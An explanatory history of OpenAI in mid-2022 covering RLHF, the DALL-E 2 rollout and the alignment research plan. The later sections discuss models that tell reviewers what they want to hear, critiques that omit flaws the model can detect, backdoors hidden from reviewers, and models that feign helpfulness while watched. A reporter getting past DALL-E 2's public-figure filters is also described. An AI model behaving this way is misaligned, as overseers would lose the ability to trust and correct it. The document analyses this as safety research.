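# OpenAI from July to September 2022: its alignment plan, DALL-E 2, Whisper and the first testing of GPT-4

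## OpenAI in the middle of 2022

OpenAI is an American company that develops artificial intelligence. In the middle of 2022 it was well known mainly to programmers and researchers. It became famous after releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT, that November. Its best-known systems in the middle of the year were GPT-3, a language model that continues or answers a piece of text, and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Between July and September OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to the public, published its plan for alignment research, released a free speech recogniser, Whisper, and finished training GPT-4, which it then tested in private. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend and, in OpenAI's usage, also making it accord with human values.

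The organisation began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its Charter OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Trying to build such a thing costs a great deal of money. In March 2019 OpenAI said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. (OpenAI dropped the caps in a restructuring in 2025, which left the nonprofit with 26% of the company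 and Microsoft with 27%, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring*.)

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. In announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus, so it planned to license technology instead. In June 2020 it nevertheless launched a product, an API through which other companies' software could send text to GPT-3 and get text back. OpenAI (2020) announced that September that it was also licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft. Selling access to GPT-3 was still its main business in the middle of 2022.

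### From predicting words to following instructions

A model like GPT-3 gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model goes through a very large body of text, predicting each word from the words before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more probable. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained this way on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could do some rudimentary translation, summarising and question answering without training aimed at those tasks. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2.

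Predicting the next word on a web page is different from doing what a user asks, though. In an example OpenAI published in January 2022, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replies with more requests of the same kind, such as to explain gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable guess at how a web page containing the user's request might continue, but it doesn't explain the moon landing.

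The remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a pretrained model behaves and takes much less compute than pretraining. OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of it. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT, with human input from about 40 contractors, called labellers. The method has three steps.

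1. Labellers write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Most of the study's prompts were requests that customers had typed into a test page on OpenAI's site.
2. The model produces between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. This took about 33,000 prompts.
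3. The first model answers some 31,000 prompts with no human judging the results. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm known as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The moon landing shows how the second step works. Suppose a labeller sees two answers. Answer A begins "People went to the moon", and answer B is the list of further requests. The labeller picks A. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and the difference between the scores stands for a probability:

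P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are 1 and −1, the predicted chance that the labeller picks A is 88%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the labeller picked A. If the labeller picked B, it would be about 2.13, and training would change the scores much more. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so labellers just have to say which answer is better, which is much easier than rating each one on an absolute scale.

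The third step carries a risk. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labellers, and a model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well and that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity the model maximises is

r(y) − β · log(p(y) / q(y))

where y is the answer, p(y) is the probability that the model now gives to it, q(y) is the probability that the model gave to it after the first step, and β sets how strong the penalty is. An answer has to earn a better score to justify drifting far from the earlier model. They also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this stage, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests. They call a loss of that kind an "alignment tax".

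### What the InstructGPT study found

The researchers trained InstructGPT models in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and asked labellers to compare their answers with those of GPT-3. The prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. Customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and got nearly the same results. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

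Safety improved less consistently. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. One would expect this from a model trained to follow instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues called it perhaps the greatest limitation of the work. They found no improvement on tests of social bias.

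Fine-tuning InstructGPT took little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one of these is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second). Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 for the first step and 60 for the reinforcement learning, or about 1.8% of the pretraining figure in total. In August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported using under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Spread over 40 people, that would be 500 hours each, roughly three months of full-time work. The same sentence mentions the win over a model 100 times larger, which is a little confusing, since the smallest InstructGPT won that comparison and the 2% appears to be for the largest. Fine-tuning the small model would have taken far less compute.

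How much the preference results show depends on who was choosing. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's written instructions and had to guess what someone else had wanted from a prompt. Pairs of labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a particular group of labellers and researchers, and they make no claim about human values in general. The study is good evidence that RLHF makes a model more useful to the people who pay for it. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that people cannot judge for themselves, because people could judge nearly all the tasks in this study.

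On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. According to a footnote, the models on sale were updated versions, which OpenAI had trained on the same feedback by a slightly different method. The study's percentages therefore only approximate the performance of the models customers were using in mid-2022.

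### Releasing in stages

OpenAI also relied on iterative deployment, its name for giving a system to growing groups of users and changing the safeguards after each step. The practice goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Over the next nine months it released four versions in order of size, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters, to give people time to study each one before the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑2 6-month follow-up* (2019), published in August, said that misuse of the third version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change the plan for the largest.

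In November 2019, OpenAI's *GPT‑2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people had rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the largest model. But a research group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat. A lack of visible misuse over nine months is fairly weak evidence, and by then nobody could have taken the smaller models back.

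OpenAI staged the release of GPT-3 differently. It kept the model to itself and gradually let more people use it, only through the API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would help pay for its research, the models were too big for most companies to run, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the system, which would be impossible if they had downloaded the model. At first it admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application they built before launch, including how open-ended it was and who would use it. In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries, which it attributed to its progress on safeguards.

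OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2 in the same way, but faster. In April 2022 it began a preview with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, who had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI said in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it had used what it learned to improve its text filters, and that it would now admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. Controlled access gives a company a chance to notice and fix problems, but it also brings in customers, and OpenAI put revenue first among its reasons for the API. A wider release by itself is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards had become good enough.

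### Who worked on safety

In late August 2022, an employee roughly estimated that about 100 people at OpenAI worked on making its systems more capable, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half of the organisation, and about a fifth of them worked on alignment. Some of the alignment researchers worked on models that OpenAI was already selling, while others looked for methods that might still work on systems too advanced for people to supervise.

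Most of OpenAI's interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, had stopped after its leader, Chris Olah, left at the end of 2020. He and other staff who left then founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. Several members of his team stayed at OpenAI, but most of them moved to other work. In its August post, OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in the field.

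It is harder to tell how much the split weakened OpenAI's other safety work. The main alignment team had seven members at the time. Four of them were still at OpenAI in August 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. But people who cared about safety had also worked in engineering and other roles, and this count doesn't include those who left.

The three researchers who signed the August plan had all helped build the method they were writing about, RLHF. Jan Leike was one of the two leads of the InstructGPT project. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was the first author of the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm used in the third step of RLHF. Jeffrey Wu was a primary author of the InstructGPT study and had earlier worked on GPT-2.

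### The quarter by date

- 18 July: OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 to show a more diverse range of people, as it explained in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.
- 20 July: DALL-E 2 entered a paid beta, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* gave users the right to sell their images.
- August: OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which it did not announce until March 2023.
- 24 August: Leike, Schulman and Wu published the plan for alignment research.
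- 19 September: OpenAI began to let DALL-E 2 users upload and edit photographs of real people's faces.
- 21 September: OpenAI released Whisper for anyone to download.
- 28 September: OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waitlist; OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) counted over 1.5 million users.

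## July to September: DALL-E 2 opens to the public

On 20 July 2022 OpenAI turned DALL-E 2 from a research preview into a paid beta. It planned to invite a million people from the waitlist over the following weeks.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how DALL-E 2 makes a picture in stages. DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. Given a caption, one model (the prior) produces the embedding of an image that would suit it. A second model (the decoder) starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until it has a picture that matches the embedding. That picture is 64 pixels wide, and two more models enlarge it, first to 256 pixels and then to 1,024.

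Beta users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after that. One credit covered either a prompt, which returned four images, or an edit or variation of an existing image, which returned three. Users could buy another 115 credits for $15, or about 13 cents a prompt and 3.3 cents an image. They could reprint and sell the images they made, including those from the preview, but OpenAI kept ownership. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this was mainly to help the company enforce its content policy. Bradford Newman, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told the same outlet that it was far from clear who owned the images.

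(A timeline on OpenAI's website now dates the beta to June. The announcement itself carries the July date, and so does an archived copy of the timeline from OpenAI (2022). Every entry before September is a month earlier in the present version than in the archived one, so this is probably a technical slip.)

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Shortly before the beta, the company described how it had changed this collection to make the model safer. First it removed images of graphic violence and sex, because a model trained on them could produce such images when asked, and sometimes when not asked.

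To find these images, OpenAI trained classifiers, models that sort images into categories. It started with a few hundred examples for each category, then had people label more images chosen to correct the classifiers' mistakes. Some of these were images that a deliberately oversensitive classifier had flagged, most of them harmless. Others looked similar to violent or sexual images that earlier versions had missed. For the final run, OpenAI set the classifiers to remove anything doubtful, because it could train the model on more images later but would find it much harder to remove something the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

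OpenAI tested the filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The second version generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, though OpenAI gave no figures. It was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version drew more men than women, while the second drew almost only men.

The captions showed the same pattern, with filtering reducing the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected two causes: the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased themselves.

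OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. It illustrated this with a dataset that is half cat photos and half dog photos. If the filters remove 50% of the cat photos and 75% of the dog photos, twice as many cat photos as dog photos remain, and a model trained on them would probably draw cats about twice as often. Counting every remaining dog photo twice restores the balance.

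With real data, nobody knows beforehand which kinds of image the filters have thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal samples from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset, to estimate which of the two an image came from. Each image in the filtered dataset then gets the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data. The probability that a dog photo came from the unfiltered sample is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 2/3 of the filtered data, and the same calculation gives them a weight of 0.75. A dog photo therefore counts for twice as much as a cat photo, which restores the equal split between dogs and cats in the unfiltered data.

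This classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would identify exactly which images the filters remove and give every remaining image the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would pick up broad categories instead.

With the weights applied, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered captions and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words when giving these results, but it repeats the earlier 14% and 6% in the same sentence, which shows which figure belongs to which word.) The distortion also shrank for most other words OpenAI checked. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered version of GLIDE with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered version on the examples of bias found earlier.

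This is fairly good evidence that reweighting repaired the damage done by the filters. It could not remove any bias already in the original data, because it was designed to match that data. A model that matched the unfiltered version perfectly would still generate more images of men than women as CEOs.

### Removing near-duplicates

OpenAI had also noticed that the predecessors of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, which raised questions of copyright and privacy. To measure this, it had a model generate an image for each of 50,000 captions from the training data and compared the results with the original images. Staff checked the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred copies, less than 1% of the images generated.

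Nearly all of the copies were simple graphics that had many near-duplicates in the training data. In OpenAI's example, the data might contain the same drawing of a clock set to different hours. A model trained repeatedly on the same clock is likely to memorise it. The obvious solution was to keep one image from each group of near-duplicates and delete the rest.

Comparing every image with every other would have meant hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. OpenAI instead sorted the images into clusters of similar ones and looked for duplicates only within a cluster. With 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a small part of the data. It missed pairs whose images fell into different clusters. Clustering a different random sample of the data moves the boundaries between clusters, so OpenAI repeated the process five times and found 97% of the pairs.

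Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would hurt the model, since pictures of a clock at different hours might help it learn to tell the time. But when people compared pictures from two otherwise identical models, they slightly preferred those from the model trained on the smaller dataset.

OpenAI then repeated the test with the same 50,000 captions and found no copies. It also compared each of the 50,000 new pictures with the entire training dataset, in case the model had copied an image with a different caption, and again found none. Finding no copies in 50,000 tries means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.006%. By September users were making two million images a day, so up to 120 a day could have been copies at that rate. The real number was probably lower, because the test used the exact captions of training images, which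 are the prompts most likely to reproduce them.

### Words added to prompts

On 18 July, two days before the beta, OpenAI made a change meant to reduce the bias that remained after reweighting. It applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not give the number of users, the prompts or the share who had said so before. The claim would fit a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

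OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found strong clues. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". The most likely explanation was that OpenAI's software had added those words to the end of the prompt and DALL-E 2 had drawn them on the sign. Jamie Simon, of the University of California, Berkeley, said that in his experience generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt.

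An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed this to New Scientist. If a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, which made it hard for the public to judge how much bias the model had picked up. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster that made the system seem less biased but did nothing about the culture that had produced the data. She was right that the model itself had not changed, but the pictures had, and a user who typed "CEO" would presumably now see more women. Aitken's objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI had not published its method or given outsiders access, so nobody else could check how well the change worked or what else it did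 to people's prompts.

### Photographs of real faces

In February 2022 OpenAI had invited about 25 outside researchers to look for flaws and harmful uses in DALL-E 2, a practice known as red teaming. The researchers worried about harassment and bullying, and recommended that OpenAI stop users from generating or uploading photorealistic faces. OpenAI did not follow this advice. According to Tiku (2022), in *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger*, chief technology officer Mira Murati said that removing the feature would have kept the company from working out how to offer it safely. OpenAI asked people in the preview not to share such pictures.

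OpenAI dropped that request in June, allowing users to share the realistic faces that DALL-E 2 invented. To protect real people, the system would now reject uploaded images containing realistic faces and attempts to depict any public figure. Previously, it had blocked only prominent politicians. In its notice, *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, OpenAI presented these blocks as the reason sharing had become acceptable. The ban on uploads was still in force when the beta opened.

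OpenAI lifted its ban on editing human faces on 19 September, about three months after introducing it. In an email to users, reported by Gizmodo (2022), the company wrote that people missed trying out outfits and hairstyles on themselves, and that a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients visualise results. It also said it had made its filters more robust and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse. Users still needed the consent of anyone whose picture they uploaded. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) said it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce this, and it is hard to see how it could, since a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed.

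The rule on public figures had gaps as well. Tiku uploaded and edited well-known pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and got DALL-E 2 to produce realistic images of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. A few attempts by one reporter can't show how often the safeguards failed, but Zuckerberg's and Musk's faces should have been among the easiest to catch.

### The end of the waitlist, and the competition

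On 28 September OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to anyone who signed up. By then more than 1.5 million people were using it, making over 2 million images a day. That averages about 1.3 images per user per day, and the 15 free credits a month were enough for about two a day, so the average user had little need to pay. The service remained in beta, and prices stayed the same.

OpenAI attributed the wider release to better safeguards. It said that real-world use had helped it improve its filters against sexual and violent content and develop new ways to stop misuse, but it published no error rates with this claim. In May, OpenAI had reported that its systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. That would make at most 450 confirmed cases among the first 3 million images. But those figures came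 from a small preview group and leave out any violations the systems missed.

OpenAI also faced considerable pressure from competitors. Midjourney, a rival image generator with looser rules, had opened to the public on 12 July, eight days before the DALL-E 2 beta. It ran on the chat service Discord, where its server soon reached the limit of 2 million members. In late August the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that people could download and run themselves. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, described restrictions like OpenAI's as a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". OpenAI allowed uploads of faces four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release and dropped the waitlist nine days later.

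VentureBeat mentioned the two rival launches alongside the end of the waitlist, but reported no evidence that they had caused it. The closest thing to direct evidence is an email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to the board on 1 October, three days after the waitlist ended. The email became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) quoted it. Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

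So Altman was thinking about Stability AI when he planned releases that week. But the passage is about a language model and does not mention DALL-E. OpenAI had also begun to widen access before either rival launched, and it had announced the million invitations a month before Stable Diffusion came out. Competition probably sped up the wider release of DALL-E 2, but the evidence shows only that the timing fits.

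In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that OpenAI shared responsibility for harm done with Stable Diffusion. By showing that such a system was possible and publishing many details of how it worked, they wrote, OpenAI had made it easier for others to fund and build one without the same protections. They thought DALL-E 2's own safeguards had worked very well, and knew of no clear case of anyone using it to make particularly offensive images. Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that users could switch off, and people were soon using the model to make pornography.

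Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a main inspiration, which supports the argument. It is less clear how much later Stable Diffusion would have arrived without DALL-E 2. Google and Meta were already developing similar systems, and Ramesh and colleagues had borrowed a training technique from Robin Rombach and colleagues, whose research was the basis for Stable Diffusion. Casper and colleagues accepted that such generators were probably inevitable, but objected to how soon this one came. Their criticism does show a limit of releasing a system in stages. OpenAI could close the account of someone who misused DALL-E 2, but that person could then download Stable Diffusion.

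### What became of DALL-E 2

On 3 November 2022 OpenAI let developers build DALL-E into their own software. By then more than 3 million people were using DALL-E and making over 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Both figures had roughly doubled in five weeks.

OpenAI later revised two of the safeguards. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the next model's risks and protections, explained that the company had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for the worst material. The change left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women that the broad filters had caused. The company this time also disclosed that it rewrote prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. It admitted that early versions had sometimes overdone this, adding people to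 scenes that had none.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed DALL-E 2 from its API on 12 May 2026, six months after giving notice, and recommended its newer GPT Image models instead. OpenAI was due to remove the last DALL-E feature from ChatGPT that August, according to Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026).

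## August: the plan for alignment research

OpenAI published its plan for alignment research, written by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, on 24 August 2022, five weeks after the DALL-E 2 beta began. The safeguards on DALL-E 2 dealt mostly with what people might do with the model, while the plan focused more on what a far more capable model might do by itself.

OpenAI wanted a training signal that matches what people intend and keeps working for very capable systems. A training signal determines which outputs training makes more likely. In RLHF it is the reward model's score, which depends on people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Most people can judge an explanation of the moon landing, but hardly anyone can find every flaw in a large program or a scientific paper, and a model trained on their judgments might learn to tell them what they want to hear. In 2023 Leike told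 Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes humans would find, whereas people want it to avoid everything it knows to be a mistake.

The plan has three pillars: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. It doesn't address whose values a system should follow, a question OpenAI called important to its mission.

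OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT, its work on the first pillar, sometimes failed to follow simple instructions and did not reliably refuse harmful ones. Some customers also found it much less creative than the plain pretrained models, a problem OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks. That supports its case for studying alignment on a product people use.

### Helping people judge

OpenAI's main approach to the second pillar was recursive reward modelling. With computer programs as the example, it works like this:

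1. People use ordinary RLHF to train a model on something they can judge alone, such as writing a short program.
2. They train an assistant to point out bugs. They can supervise this too, because confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding every bug.
3. A person and the assistant together judge a harder task, such as writing a large program. Their verdicts train a new reward model, which in turn trains a model to do that task.
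4. The new model helps people build assistants for still harder tasks, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI also mentioned two related methods. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. In iterated amplification, a person works with AI assistants to solve problems that neither could solve alone. A new model then learns from the results and becomes the next assistant.

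Recursive reward modelling works only as long as judging a task with help stays easier than doing it. It could also go wrong gradually. OpenAI warned that AI assistance might amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Filan raised a version of this problem, in which people might reward an assistant for criticisms that merely sound right and then use it to train the next one. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern. He proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the assisted humans caught it.

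OpenAI cited three finished projects as evidence. One was a model that summarised books and also wrote chapter summaries, so that people could judge the book summary without reading the whole book. Another was WebGPT, which browsed the web and supplied quotes and links to help people check facts. On simple questions, people already preferred its answers to those written by humans. This shows that WebGPT wrote good answers, but it doesn't show that the links helped people judge answers more accurately.

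The critique study, which William Saunders and colleagues published in June 2022, is much better evidence. They trained a model to criticise its own summaries, which answered questions about a text. People who saw these criticisms found 50% more flaws on average than people who didn't. The result held even for summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong.

Leike described to Filan the kind of trial behind this work. Researchers take an answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show a person one of the two at random, and the person judges, with or without an assistant's help, whether anything is wrong with it. Since the researchers know which version they made worse, they don't need an expert to tell whether the person was right.

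The same pairs can test whether an assistant is holding something back. Researchers train one copy of the model to tell the good version from the flawed one, and ask another to write a critique. They then calculate

gap = accuracy at spotting the flawed version − share of critiques that name the flaw

If a model spots the flawed version 90% of the time but names the flaw in only 60% of its critiques, the gap is 30 percentage points, and the model can presumably detect flaws that its critiques leave out. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a December 2022 essay, Leike wrote that the gap in the critique study was surprisingly small, but it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

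He also called the 50% gain surprisingly strong for a task that people don't find hard. One explanation he offered was that the labellers weren't very careful. If so, some of the gain came from making up for their carelessness, and it is hard to know how much would remain with careful experts working on a problem they find difficult.

### Handing the research to AI

Leike had proposed the third pillar in March 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working no matter how capable AI systems became, and it expected finding one to be very difficult. Its researchers instead planned to build a system just capable enough, and aligned enough, to make faster progress on alignment research than they could themselves. That system would help align its successor, and people would spend more and more of their time reviewing the systems' work.

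The argument needs four premises:

- Judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.
- Systems with human-level ability in a few relevant fields are enough.
- Such systems are easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people.
- They become useful before they become dangerous.

OpenAI stated the first three. It left the last one implicit, but included its possible failure in the post's list of limitations.

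In December the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, responded with *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish one. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, and asked readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's approach.

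One reader complained that the plan relied on critical assumptions without a way to notice if they were false. He thought OpenAI should publish predictions and commit to changing course if they failed. In his December essay, Leike listed things OpenAI could measure, including the gap described above and how much effort people need to get past a model's safeguards. But he conceded that OpenAI had no such measure yet for aligning AGI, and he did not specify a result that would make OpenAI abandon the plan.

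### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Leike argued that in most fields, judging work is easier than doing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most relevant example was NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when two committees considered the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept or reject them, and 94% of the time on accepting the top-rated ones.

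Leike thought these rates were much higher than the agreement among OpenAI's own labellers. That is doubtful for the 77% agreement between NeurIPS committees. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree about 62% of the time (¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾). The InstructGPT labellers agreed 73% of the time when choosing between two answers, where chance gives 50%. After allowing for chance, the labellers agreed slightly more than the committees did. The committees did better than chance, so the reviews contain some information, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

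Alignment researchers disagree more than most researchers about which work is good. When Filan raised this, Leike said that the field was immature and that it was still easier to recognise a good paper than to write one. He also argued that if nobody could judge alignment research, human researchers would be stuck too, because whoever found a solution couldn't convince anyone else. He is probably right about that, but it doesn't show that people can judge alignment research.

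The hardest case is a system that tries to mislead its reviewers. In an example from Leike's December essay, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the numbers were controlled will miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it might even be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Leike's answer was to reject any work the system can't justify. If a model's code relies on a certain number being prime and the model can't show that it is, the assistant flags the missing evidence and people reject the code, whether or not the model was honest. This wastes some good work, but he thought that was acceptable for a research system, which doesn't have to compete with other products. The rule is sensible for claims that visibly lack support, but it helps much less with the backdoor, where nobody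 notices that anything needs justifying.

### How much ability is enough

Leike expected AI systems to take over research one kind of task at a time. A system might write the code for an experiment, interpret the results or suggest what to try next. People could judge each piece of work straight away, so the system would not have to pursue goals over months or years.

Filan pointed out that choosing the next experiment well seems to require an idea of the whole project, and that this was in tension with Leike's hope of automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. Leike replied that people could put the broad goal in the prompt and would not need to train the system on how the project turned out years later.

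There is a reason he wanted such a high share. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people still do the rest at their old speed, research can become at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. Automating half the work at most doubles the speed, while automating 99% could make it 100 times as fast. The human remainder therefore matters a great deal, and it would probably include decisions about what to work on. Leike wrote in December that this was the part he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt. It is hard to see how he could keep it in human hands and also get the very large gains.

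### Inner alignment

Leike thought a research system would be easier to align than, say, an AI chief executive, because it could work without internet access or a lasting memory and would not have to set its own goals. It could also do its job while being worse than people at most unrelated things.

Critics thought the plan neglected inner alignment, which means making sure that a model comes to pursue what its training signal rewards. Giving the model the right signal is a separate problem, called outer alignment. An AI research assistant whose reviewers catch every mistake during training would get full marks whether it was trying to do good research or only cared about getting approval. The difference might appear only later, when it had a chance to get approval by cheating.

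dkirmani (2022) shared the post on the forum LessWrong under the title *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*, and a user, Chris_Leong, asked about the plan for inner alignment. William_S, who worked at OpenAI, linked to an essay by Leike on the subject but wasn't sure the approach would work in the worst case, and hoped for something more robust. Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he couldn't speak for OpenAI, guessed that inner alignment might not need a solution at first, because limited systems that people didn't fully trust could help with research, including research on that problem.

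In December Leike wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown inner misalignment emerging in a language model. He suggested that people keep evaluating systems after training and retrain them when they start to pursue the wrong goal. This works only if people notice the change before the system does anything irreversible.

Retraining doesn't help much against a system that hides its goals. Leike acknowledged to Wiblin that a model that wants to help and one that only pretends to would look exactly the same while people were watching. By then his plan included tests that researchers would keep out of training, so that a model could not simply learn to pass them. One was interpretability, which the August plan had neglected. This improved the plan, though Leike said interpretability had not yet produced decisive results on language models.

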